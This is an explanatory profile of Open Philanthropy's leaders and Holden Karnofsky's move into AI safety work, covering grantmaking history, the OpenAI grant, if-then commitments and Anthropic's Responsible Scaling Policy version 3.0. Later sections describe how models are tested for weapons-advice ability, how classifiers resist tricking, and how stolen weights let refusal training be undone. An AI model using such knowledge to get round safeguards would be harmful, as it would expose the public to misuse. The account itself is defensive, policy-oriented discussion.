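# Dustin Moskovitz, Holden Karnofsky and the leadership of Open Philanthropy

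## How the partnership worked, from GiveWell Labs to an independent Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy is an American organisation that researches where charitable money can do the most good and advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of the money for its grants comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. In *Our Story*, they say the foundation has given more than $5 billion so far.

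Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, was its first chief technology officer and left to start the software company Asana, which he ran until 2025. Tuna was a reporter for the Wall Street Journal before she became president of Good Ventures. Holden Karnofsky was an analyst at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. In 2007 he founded GiveWell with a colleague, Elie Hassenfeld, to search for charities with strong evidence that their work succeeds. Alexander Berger joined GiveWell straight from Stanford in 2011 and began running Open Philanthropy in 2021, at first as co-chief executive with Karnofsky. *Giving in the Light of Reason*, a 2018 profile of the organisation in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes Tuna, Karnofsky and Berger as followers of effective altruism, a movement that uses reason and evidence to look for the ways of doing the most good.

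### Founding

In 2010 Tuna and Moskovitz signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. Moskovitz had Asana to run, so Tuna took on the work of deciding where the money should go. She left her job and visited large foundations, where some people advised her to think about causes that touched her heart. This didn't help her much, because she wanted to do as much good as possible in whatever field. Reading the philosopher Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save* led her to GiveWell, and a friend put her in touch with Karnofsky. Over a Sunday brunch they talked about adding iodine to salt, a cheap way to protect children's mental development. Tuna told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that she came away wondering how many other promising and neglected causes there were.

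She joined GiveWell's board in April 2011. By the end of that year, Good Ventures had given $50,000 to GiveWell and decided to give another $1.1 million to charities on GiveWell's list.

GiveWell Labs began in September 2011. In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) wrote that the project was a response to two limits on GiveWell's existing research. GiveWell declared its fields of search in advance and ruled out everything else. It also recommended charities without knowing how much money would follow, which restricted it to groups that could use almost any sum well. The new project would take about a quarter of GiveWell's research time and consider any cause, with at least $1 million from donors Karnofsky did not name. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* instead traces the project to GiveWell's meeting with Tuna and Moskovitz. The two explanations are compatible, since GiveWell wanted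 to widen its search and the couple needed someone to do that research.

### The rules of 2012

By June 2012 the two organisations were cooperating so closely that Karnofsky published the terms. They would "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped, wrote Karnofsky (2012), in *GiveWell and Good Ventures*, while remaining separate legal entities. The arrangement worked like this:

1. Work that ranked high with both organisations went onto a common priority list.
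2. They divided the work on that list by consensus, so that nobody did the same research twice.
3. Requests for money in a shared area took a single route. If GiveWell was managing the area, Tuna passed the request on and did not evaluate it herself.
4. Where they could not agree, each organisation decided what to do with its own money, and neither had any authority over the other's.

As a hypothetical example, a university group writes to Tuna in late 2012 to ask for $400,000 to study a neglected disease. The subject is on the common list and GiveWell is managing it, so she forwards the letter to GiveWell. GiveWell's staff interview the researchers and read their confidential plans. Once the researchers give permission, the staff share the plans with Tuna. The staff favour the grant, Tuna agrees, and Good Ventures pays.

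Now suppose that everything goes the same way until the last step, but Tuna doubts that the study will lead anywhere, and she and Karnofsky still disagree after talking it over. GiveWell can then spend any money of its own on the study or look for another donor, but it cannot spend Good Ventures' money. If Tuna had wanted the grant and GiveWell had opposed it, Good Ventures could still have funded it.

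Although the rule formally treated both sides alike, the funder kept the final say on nearly any large grant because it had almost all the money. GiveWell Labs started with a guaranteed $1 million, while the Stanford Social Innovation Review cited an estimate of $14.3 billion for Moskovitz's fortune at the end of 2017. Karnofsky reported in 2012 that the two sides had not yet had a disagreement they couldn't resolve. He thought two nonprofits could work this way because they had no profits to divide, though he acknowledged that the arrangement might be rare because it was a bad idea.

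Later accounts agree that Moskovitz and Tuna had the final say over grants. Berger (2024) recalled in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that the approval process in the very early days was an email to Tuna. He added that Open Philanthropy had only ever recommended grants and did not ultimately control the couple's money. By 2016, grants also needed Karnofsky's approval. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, he used the word "recommended" for grants that a staff member had proposed and that both he and Tuna had approved.

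Tuna had a veto, but Good Ventures had no researchers of its own to help her form a separate opinion. She said in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 Stanford PACS interview, that she and Moskovitz had chosen to build a shared project with GiveWell instead of hiring foundation staff. She was closely involved in choosing causes early on, and she published notes on more than 100 conversations with funders, charities and academics. But most of the proposals that reached her came from people who worked for Karnofsky, which gave him a great deal of influence over money he did not control.

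### A separate organisation

In August 2014 GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project, which shortened its name to Open Philanthropy in 2019. Karnofsky (2014) wrote in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that the partners wanted a name that belonged to neither of them, and that the project was becoming very different from GiveWell's search for proven charities. At this stage Open Philanthropy was only a brand, and the people who worked on it were still staff of GiveWell or Good Ventures.

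The legal separation took effect on 1 June 2017. By then most staff worked for either GiveWell or Open Philanthropy, not both, and Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, worried that Open Philanthropy's more debatable grants could harm GiveWell's reputation for caution. He stepped down as co-executive director of GiveWell and continued to lead Open Philanthropy. The new organization was a limited liability company, so it gave up the tax deduction on its running costs but was free to recommend investments and, in principle, political donations.

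The company employed the staff but made no grants itself. The money still flowed mainly through Good Ventures and donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity from which a donor recommends gifts. Advice and money therefore remained separate, as they had been since 2012, but the funders' position within the adviser changed. Tuna had sat on GiveWell's board since 2011, and now she and Moskovitz held two of the five seats on the board that oversaw Open Philanthropy, alongside Hassenfeld, Berger and Karnofsky.

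### How Karnofsky thought about choosing causes

The team compared causes by three criteria: how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little attention other funders give it, and whether a donor could make progress on it. These criteria work well enough within a field, but they do not settle how to compare a malaria charity with a campaign for hens, because that depends on how much one thinks a hen's suffering matters.

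Karnofsky worked through that case in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). GiveWell estimated that its top charity could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at food companies spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of about 100 hen-years, at a cent each. Someone who values a hen's year as highly as a human's must conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. Valuing the human year 100 times as much reduces that factor to 100, and believing that hens do not suffer in a way that matters reduces it to zero.

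Karnofsky used the word "worldview" for a set of debatable beliefs like these, partly moral and partly factual, that favours one sort of giving. His answer was to put substantial money behind each worldview he found plausible, mainly because extra money achieves less and less as more goes to any one of them. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others, and that ten times the money in any one achieves only twice as much. Spreading the money evenly would yield 14 units of good, one from each of the nine ordinary worldviews and five from the best, while putting it all into the best would yield ten.

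The result depends on the gap between worldviews being modest. On the same assumptions, a worldview more than nine times as good as the rest would deserve all the money, and the hen example produced factors of 100 or more. Karnofsky accepted that the argument fails when one option is better by orders of magnitude. But after allowing for doubts about the whole method of calculation, he judged the plausible worldviews to be roughly comparable, though he admitted he could not easily model this judgement. His second argument, which did not need a common scale, was that people with different values, bargaining before they knew which of them would be rich, would agree that the rich one should fund the others' causes too. Under his assumption about returns, the rich person's own cause would lose half of what it could have achieved, and the other causes would gain far more.

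Neither argument determines how large each share should be, and Karnofsky had no formula. Open Philanthropy's leaders and funders therefore had to use their judgement to decide the split between, say, AI risk and global health.

His other well-known idea was hits-based giving. In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, he compared two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 early deaths and the other with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The expected value is the same, and Karnofsky saw no reason to prefer the safe grant. He suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of philanthropy's achievements, and he pointed to the Rockefeller Foundation's research on crop yields and Katharine McCormick's funding of the work that led to the contraceptive pill.

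A funder who takes this seriously cannot insist on strong evidence or expert consensus, because ideas that already have those usually have funders too. Karnofsky also concluded that as few people as possible should make each decision, since a committee's compromise is unlikely to be an extraordinary bet. He wanted the specialist who knew a cause best to ultimately decide its grants, with less scrutiny from above as trust grew. He conceded that outsiders would often think such decisions were overconfident, and that they would sometimes be right.

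### The turn towards AI risk

One person's change of mind could therefore move a lot of money, as Karnofsky's did on AI risk. In 2007 he first encountered the argument that advanced AI might pursue goals its makers did not intend, and he assumed that experts had good reasons for ignoring it. In a September 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, he explained why he had stopped believing this. As he got to know AI researchers and saw how Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was received, he came to think that no established field had the relevant expertise and that the question had attracted very little attention for its importance. He had also become more willing to back projects that rest on reasoning and offer no quick feedback on whether they work. He wrote that his shift from sceptic to advocate was a major factor in the organisation's decision to take up AI risk.

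Tuna's account fits his. She told Stanford PACS that her main interest was global health for most of her time in philanthropy, and that when the AI grants began in 2015 she did not fully share her colleagues' sense of urgency but relied on their judgement. Berger (2024), in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, credited Karnofsky with leading the organisation to put much more weight on global catastrophic risks, meaning dangers such as engineered pandemics and uncontrolled AI that could kill or disempower a large part of humanity. These are recollections by close colleagues, two of them written years later, but they all suggest that the adviser persuaded the funder.

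Open Philanthropy recommended over $100 million of grants in 2016, up from under $20 million in 2015, and about $11 million of that went to AI risk. Karnofsky listed grants of $5.56 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, $2.4 million for a machine-learning institute in Montreal, about $2 million for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and $500,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Biosecurity and criminal justice reform each received almost twice as much as AI.

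### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory a little over a year old, in three yearly payments of $10 million. The grant was general support, which OpenAI could spend as it chose. In return, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), study of future policy problems and good basic research.

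OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy to ask for safety funding, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal. It justified the grant mainly by the access it would gain to OpenAI. It thought that if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world profoundly, arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group devoted only to reducing risk. A funder close to OpenAI could respond to situations that nobody could predict in 2017. Open Philanthropy also noted that OpenAI had other large donors, so $30 million would not make it dependent on one source. It wrote that it could not practicably explain all its reasoning about the size of the grant, and it disclosed that Karnofsky had close personal ties to OpenAI researchers.

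Critics noticed the size of the OpenAI grant. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted it as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants together. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then what OpenAI gained was an endorsement as a safety project. Open Philanthropy had expected OpenAI, as a leading laboratory, to lend legitimacy to the small field of safety research. Both could happen at once, but Open Philanthropy did not address the endorsement of OpenAI on its grant page. Hoffman's count is consistent with later figures. In 2018 the Stanford Social Innovation Review put all of Open Philanthropy's giving on AI safety so far at about $51 million, of which OpenAI's share was nearly three-fifths.

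Open Philanthropy planned to decide whether to renew its funding after three years by asking whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing AI risk, or whether its own involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI become one. The second question is hard to answer from public evidence because outsiders can't easily trace influence inside a boardroom. Karnofsky kept his board seat until 2021, after the three years of funding had ended.

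## How Karnofsky handed over to Alexander Berger

In 2018, a year after Open Philanthropy became a separate organisation, Karnofsky, Berger, Tuna and Moskovitz began discussing how it could run without Karnofsky. The handover lasted until 2024, and Karnofsky gave up the top job nine months before he left the organisation.

| Date | Karnofsky | Berger |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Co-chief executive, overseeing AI risk, biosecurity and other work on the long-run future | Co-chief executive, overseeing global health, science, farm animal welfare and other causes |
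| 8 March 2023 | Begins a leave of absence | Runs the organisation alone |
| 27 July 2023 | Becomes Director of AI Strategy | Becomes sole chief executive |
| 29 April 2024 | Leaves the staff for the Carnegie Endowment but stays on the board | Remains sole chief executive |

### Two chief executives

Berger's promotion to co-CEO in 2021 formalised an existing division of work, as Karnofsky wrote in *Open Philanthropy’s New Co-CEO*. Berger had for some time led most of the work whose results people could verify within their own lifetimes, while Karnofsky had turned increasingly to longtermist causes, which aim to improve the very long-run future. Both men reported directly to the board.

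Karnofsky kept AI risk, biosecurity and the effort to get more people working to protect the long-run future, partly through the effective altruism movement. Berger took global health and development (including the grants to GiveWell's charities), scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform. He also led the research fellows who looked for new causes in his half. Karnofsky later wrote that this had put Berger in charge of more than half of the organisation's staff and giving. Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that his half accounted for roughly 70% of all funding through 2022.

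Berger's staff judged grants by how much they would add to health or wellbeing, and generally expected to see results within about ten years. Karnofsky's staff judged grants by how much they would raise the chance of a good and very long-lasting future. Staff can estimate how many years of life a malaria programme saves. If they fund training for AI safety researchers, they can count how many trainees find jobs in the field, but they may wait decades to learn whether the work made a catastrophe less likely.

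Berger's half took the name Global Health and Wellbeing. Karnofsky dropped the older label, "near-termist", because it gave the false impression that this half placed no value on future generations. In 2023 the longtermist half became Global Catastrophic Risks, a name Berger preferred because he did not think the dangers of AI and engineered pandemics were only long-term.

This division gave Berger two years of practice at running most of Open Philanthropy, but no formal charge of AI risk.

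### Why Karnofsky stepped back

Open Philanthropy's staff learned on 20 January 2023 that Karnofsky would take a leave of absence, and the public learned on 23 February. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that he would be away from 8 March for about three months, possibly longer, to try working on AI safety himself. Berger would run the organisation alone, as he had during Karnofsky's parental leave in 2021.

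Karnofsky gave two reasons. First, he thought that transformative AI might arrive within the decade. He did not put the chance above 50%, but it was too high for his comfort, and he suspected he could help more by working on the problem directly than by making grants. Second, he preferred helping to build several organisations to running one indefinitely. He wrote that his goal at both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had been, from the first day, to build something that could be great without him and then move on. He thought this had gone well at GiveWell under Elie Hassenfeld.

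The second reason explains the early stages better. The four had been discussing a handover since 2018, and Berger became co-chief executive more than a year before ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation. The first reason helps explain why Karnofsky left when he did and what he did next. When a reader asked whether he now expected AI to arrive sooner, he said the move was partly about timing, partly about the opportunities he saw and partly about Open Philanthropy's stage of development. He added that he was not sprinting, and that as a father he generally worked less than he had a few years before.

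Karnofsky planned to start with AI safety standards. AI companies would commit in writing not to build or deploy systems that posed too much risk to the world, and systematic tests would identify those systems. Companies would enforce the standards on themselves at first, and governments might later turn them into regulation. Some companies were already interested. He wanted to help the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit then working on such tests, and others to write standards that gave real protection and that the major companies would still sign.

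While Karnofsky was on leave, Berger still wrote of a "potential leadership transition". Karnofsky might return, or he might leave to start or join another organisation.

### Whether he had more influence as a funder

Within two hours of the public announcement, Moskovitz commented on Karnofsky's post that he was "excited and frankly somewhat relieved" by the change and had full confidence in Berger as sole chief executive. His relief seems to have been about the need for Karnofsky's work on AI risk, not about Karnofsky giving up the job, since he also wrote that people with Karnofsky's knowledge of the subject were in "shockingly short supply" and urgently needed.

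Moskovitz was partly answering a commenter called Cinera, who was surprised and confused by the decision. Cinera had expected Karnofsky to contribute much more to AI safety as head of Open Philanthropy, where few others could match his experience and position. Moskovitz agreed that Karnofsky had a lot of leverage in that job, but thought he could apply what he knew more directly to solving the problem.

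Other commenters questioned the contrast between funding and direct work. catherio argued that getting companies to agree on standards had little in common with writing code or research papers. It was a form of leadership, and Karnofsky was likely to excel at it. Michael_PJ agreed that a plan to learn machine learning and start coding would have been very different. Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher speaking for herself, thought that even this could make sense, because concrete research might prepare him to build his own safety team. Buck noted that Karnofsky had spent much of the previous year or two writing a blog, which suggests that he had already stopped thinking that managing a funder was the best use of all his time.

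The strength of Cinera's objection depends on how replaceable Karnofsky was. The money and the staff who investigated grants stayed when he stepped back, so AI safety lost only the difference between his judgement and his successor's. Suppose, with invented figures, that his half of the organisation gave away $200 million a year. If his decisions made the average dollar 5% more useful than a successor's would, the loss was equivalent to $10 million in grants a year, and good work on safety standards could plausibly be worth more than that. If they made it 50% more useful, the loss was equivalent to $100 million a year, and the move is much harder to defend.

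When Karnofsky left in 2024, Moskovitz wrote that the couple's last fourteen years of giving would have looked very different without him, particularly in farm animal welfare and AI, which other advisers probably wouldn't have mentioned. Most of this very large effect came from choosing the causes, and by 2023 Open Philanthropy had been funding work on AI risk for eight years. It still had to decide how fast to expand and whom to back while AI was advancing quickly. None of the replies explained who would make those decisions in Karnofsky's place, and Open Philanthropy took a long time to settle the matter.

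Jack Malde, another commenter, was worried because he understood that Berger favoured global health over longtermist causes. He asked whether giving to longtermist causes might now fall. Moskovitz replied that this oversimplified Berger's views and that he expected such giving to rise. He added that this was one of the few decisions that he, Tuna, Karnofsky and Berger had always made together, and in context "this" meant how much money should go to longtermist causes. If he was right, Karnofsky had never set that amount alone, and Berger would not be able to either.

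### Stepping down and leaving

The leave became permanent in July. In *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) announced Berger's appointment on behalf of the board, along with his own new title, Director of AI Strategy. He would now work exclusively on AI. In February he had expected to join or start another organisation if he made that choice, but he now wrote that he did not yet want to, and that Open Philanthropy was the best place for his work for the time being. Tuna added that she and Moskovitz had worked closely with Berger for many years and that the organisation was in good hands.

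Karnofsky stayed on the staff for another nine months. On 29 April 2024 he became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy research institute, and he gave different reasons for this second move. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) wrote that he no longer had much to do with grants, but that his history made it easy for people to think otherwise. He wanted to get away from the power dynamics of philanthropy, in which people who hope for a grant have a reason to agree with the person who might approve it. He also thought Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding, especially because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was president of the AI company Anthropic.

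Karnofsky had stopped running Open Philanthropy to work on AI, and he left it to make clear that he was no longer a funder. Accounts often merge the two steps. *Holden Karnofsky*, a short biography from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, goes straight from his time as co-chief executive to Carnegie. Berger was more exact when he announced the departure, writing that Karnofsky had helped to run the organisation "through July 2023", though in practice Berger had been running it alone since March of that year. Dating the change of leader to Karnofsky's departure credits him with almost fourteen months of decisions that were Berger's responsibility.

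Karnofsky kept his seat on the board in April 2024, "at least for the time being". He had left by 2025, when Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page listed only the other four members of the company's 2017 board. He was not on the separate board of the organisation's research nonprofit either.

### Who took over the work on catastrophic risks

Emily Oehlsen took over Global Health and Wellbeing, the half of Open Philanthropy that Berger had led. Oehlsen, an economist who had worked at the AI laboratory DeepMind and at Uber, joined Open Philanthropy as a research fellow in April 2021. She was already running Global Health and Wellbeing in practice by early 2023 and became its managing director in July. The July announcement included no equivalent appointment for Karnofsky's half.

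About six months later, on 1 February 2024, Berger announced in *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team* that Howie Lempel had just taken over that half as interim managing director for global catastrophic risks. Lempel had led Open Philanthropy's first work on these risks in 2014 and had since run 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity. Berger called the role "a very big one" and wrote that he and Lempel wanted some time to try things out, but that he hoped to make the appointment permanent.

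Other posts in the same half changed hands. Claire Zabel stepped down after more than five years as head of the team that helps people enter the field, though she continued to oversee biosecurity. Eli Rose became the team's interim head. Cotra, who had managed the grants for technical research on AI safety, decided in 2024 to focus on tracking what AI systems could do. Open Philanthropy looked for a senior outsider to replace her but did not find one, and Peter Favaloro took over late in the year.

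In March 2024 Berger accepted some of the blame for the shortage of leaders. Grants for catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the staff working on them had only doubled. The four most senior people on that side had all been there for at least five years, three of them for at least eight. Berger credited Karnofsky's early recruiting for this, but also took it as a sign that Open Philanthropy had been poor at giving others the chance to lead. He had almost missed Lempel himself, until a colleague told him that Lempel might be available. Karnofsky had spent years preparing for Berger to run the organisation, but nobody seems to have prepared a successor for Karnofsky's half of it.

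Berger wrote in the same review that he was working more closely with Tuna and Moskovitz than before, and that Tuna in particular wanted to be more involved. Some decisions that staff would recently have made on their own would now reflect the couple's views. He welcomed this and thought both still deferred to the staff to an appropriate degree.

Lempel's appointment did not become permanent. Late in 2024 Open Philanthropy advertised for a permanent managing director. According to its *Managing Director, Global Catastrophic Risks*, the new head would report to Berger, manage about 45 people and have the final say within the organisation on most grant recommendations in the area. Open Philanthropy was also willing to limit the job to AI if that suited the best candidate.

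It ended up giving the work to Oehlsen. She had taken over biosecurity in mid-2024. In March 2025, Berger announced in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) that she was also taking over AI that month and had become president, second only to him. Tuna, the previous president, became chair and kept the same responsibilities. The new leadership team had no separate head of global catastrophic risks, and only Berger and Oehlsen remained from the team he had introduced a year earlier. He acknowledged that this was a lot of change for the staff to manage, and that for part of 2024 they had worked under several interim leaders at once.

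Karnofsky's work on AI passed to a lasting successor, Oehlsen, two years after his leave began. She still led AI and biosecurity in 2026, by which time the organisation had become Coefficient Giving. She ran the portfolio with a deputy, George Rosenfeld, who had joined a month before Karnofsky left. Coefficient Giving's *George Rosenfeld* page lists technical AI safety among the teams he oversees.

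## Karnofsky at Carnegie and Anthropic, and Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

While other people took over Karnofsky's grantmaking, he kept working on the safety standards he had taken up during his leave. In 2023 he worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, on a type of company policy called a responsible scaling policy. Anthropic published the first one that September. Karnofsky had promoted the idea mostly in private, but at the Carnegie Endowment he began explaining it to people outside the field.

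### If-then commitments

These policies rest on what Karnofsky (2024) called if-then commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. A company promises to have specified protections in place if a model has a specified dangerous ability, and to delay the model if those protections are not ready. Karnofsky called the dangerous ability a "tripwire".

His main example concerned chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make one, and very few of those want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would give that knowledge to anyone who could use the model. The commitment works like this:

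1. The ability: the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky had in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.
2. The test: ideally, researchers would give the model to one group of novices and only search engines and textbooks to another, then compare how many succeeded. Nobody could run that experiment safely, so testers would substitute a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. They could also start with something much cheaper, such as questions about biology and chemistry.
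3. The protection: the company may release the model only in a form from which even a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

In a hypothetical case, a company's new model answers the biology questions worse than a person with a search engine. It is probably a poor weapons adviser, so the company can release it without special protections. The next model answers them better than most experts. This does not prove that it is dangerous, because answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work. The company therefore runs the harder test, and three of 50 novices with the model complete the harmless task, against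 one of 50 without it. The 6% success rate with the model is just below the 10% line. Karnofsky's framework allows for a buffer, so the protections apply when an ability seems near. If outside testers can still trick the model into giving the advice, the company has to delay the release.

Karnofsky thought this could appeal both to people who expected dangerous AI soon, since they would get protections soon, and to people who thought it was far off, since they would expect little burden beyond the tests.

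He also acknowledged that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that the framework would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination. Until then, a company could include an escape clause that let it drop its commitments if a rival without commitments was close to building more capable models. The clause would keep careful companies from falling behind, but it would also make the promise weakest under intense competition, when it would matter most.

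In December, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) considered where the tripwires should be. Companies had published theirs with little explanation of how they chose them. Karnofsky looked for abilities that might appear fairly soon and carried a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. His six candidates included helping a state's weapons programme, finding new software vulnerabilities much faster and automating AI research itself. He proposed pairing each with a "limit eval", the hardest test anyone could run in practice. If a model passed, there would be no practical way left to show that it lacked the ability, so the company should act as if the model might have it.

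Karnofsky stressed that all this was a first draft. Six days later, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky 2024) argued for handling risk much as companies handle products, by releasing early versions and improving them, and he was soon revising one of those early versions himself.

### The case for working inside Anthropic

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce the hire, and the news came out the next month when *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) appeared in Fortune. He was a "member of technical staff", a title that most of the company's employees share, and reported to the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. He worked mainly on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). By his own account, he had started to spend a lot of time advising the company on it about a year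 after its adoption, so this work began while he was still at Carnegie.

He described the job in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Besides the RSP, he worked on which harms from future models Anthropic should guard against and how secure its systems needed to be. He also hoped to persuade the company to plan for the danger that a small group might use AI to seize power.

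Karnofsky argued that a company with some of the best models can reduce risk in ways that others can't. It can develop safety measures and make them cheap enough for competitors to copy. One of his examples was Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder to trick a model into breaking its rules. He compared this to solar power, which heavy spending on research eventually made competitive on price. A company known for being responsible may also attract talented staff, which puts pressure on its rivals to become more responsible. Finally, the company can study how powerful models behave and make its findings public.

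Karnofsky emphatically disagreed with the many people worried about AI who think that joining the race is wrong in itself. They see the race as a coordination problem, in which every company would prefer to go slower but fears being overtaken. He thought that many of the people building AI did not believe in the risks or did not care about them, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. He expected progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his views left the AI companies, and he thought the overall effect of their leaving would be bad.

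The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the situation had been different in 2019, when there were only a few leading laboratories, their leaders seemed more worried, and restraint by one might have encouraged the others. Karnofsky partly agreed, but he thought the slowdown would have been moderate even then, and less valuable because people would not have done much with the extra time.

His argument relies on a prediction about rivals' behaviour, and he admitted he would look foolish if they all secretly wanted a slowdown. It also does not settle how much a strong competitor adds to the pressure, since companies that would race without Anthropic might race harder because of it.

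Karnofsky did not think everyone concerned about AI should work at Anthropic, and part of his reasoning for joining applied only to him. He considered independence a nonprofit's great advantage, but he was married to Anthropic's president, so he thought nobody would see him as independent wherever he worked. A few years earlier he had doubted that any company could keep up with the leaders and still put safety first. He now thought Anthropic was doing both, though he warned that this might not last.

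Wiblin also asked what would make Anthropic stop. Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, gave an answer that was already more complicated than a simple if-then rule. He said that no level of ability alone would decide it. If a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop. If the signs were unclear, his answer would depend on whether a pause would persuade governments or other companies to act.

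### Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published version 3.0 of the RSP on 24 February 2026, and Karnofsky had led its development. The clearest outside account is by Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. These were the main changes:

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required protections in place, subject to an escape clause | No commitment to pause |
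| Protections for future models | Presented as Anthropic's own commitments | Stronger ones are mostly recommendations for the whole industry |
| Existing protections | Required | Still required, whatever competitors do |
| Safety goals | Set by what would keep risk acceptable | A public roadmap of "ambitious but achievable" goals, which are not binding |
| Reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a report every three to six months on overall risk, including some models used only inside the company |

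Karnofsky had pushed for these changes since February 2025, a month after he joined. He accepted much of the responsibility for them and said he was enthusiastic about the result. He thought the RSP was never meant to make Anthropic stop on its own while others continued, but acknowledged that the company had let people think it was.

His reasons came largely from seeing how the old policy had worked. He thought it had succeeded where its targets were difficult but possible. Making models resist attempts to extract weapons advice required cooperation from teams across the company, many of which had other priorities, and he believed Anthropic would not have got as far without something like the RSP. The next targets were much harder. They implied protecting the model weights from state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders thought models might well reach the abilities that would require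 this within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

He also thought the old rules were distorting the company's judgement of risk. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, its own policy would call for a slowdown that could badly damage the business. That created enormous pressure to find that the model was still below the threshold. He did not believe the company had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself.

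A third problem was that the evidence was less clear than the framework assumed. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping novices build weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected AI companies to face this kind of uncertainty for a long time. He feared that a company that paused on its own during that period would look alarmist and help its competitors.

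Some of this was consistent with the Carnegie papers, which had allowed for escape clauses and frequent revision. But Karnofsky's view of how to set the commitments had changed. In 2024 he started from a danger and asked what protection would keep the risk low. In 2026 he wanted a company to promise what it could realistically achieve, and to set out separately what the whole industry would have to do to be safe. The newer approach makes promises easier to keep, but a company can keep all of them while the danger grows.

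Williams and Freund argued that the loss of the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps government action, while a report that admits the risk is too high but justifies release anyway would cause less alarm. They also worried that companies that had modelled their policies on Anthropic's might now weaken them without adding any new reporting. Anthropic would still assess its own risks in most cases, since the policy requires an independent review of the risk reports only under narrow conditions. They suggested further promises that would be little burden to Anthropic, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

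Their first reaction was rather negative, but they became more positive as they studied the details. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the escape clause had always made the promise conditional. Given that, they preferred an honest policy to one that the company would abandon under pressure. They also valued the reporting on internal models, which no other leading company did in a structured way. They concluded that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how its competitors respond.

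Williams and Freund's strongest objection was that Anthropic should be campaigning harder for rules that bind everyone, since it justified the new version mainly by saying that some protections make sense only if its rivals adopt them too. Karnofsky's view of the race strengthens this point, because companies that don't want to slow down won't agree to do so. He told 80,000 Hours that reaching a low level of risk would require government policy, but he mostly declined to judge whether Anthropic was outspoken enough and left that to its policy team.

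By early 2026 eleven other companies had published frameworks similar to the RSP, and Williams and Freund credited these frameworks with helping lay the foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is roughly the path from voluntary promises to law that Karnofsky had hoped for at Carnegie. But in his assessment, no government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause.

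### The conflict of interest

Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic and is its president, and her brother Dario is the chief executive. Karnofsky therefore helps write the rules for a company in which his family has a very large financial stake.

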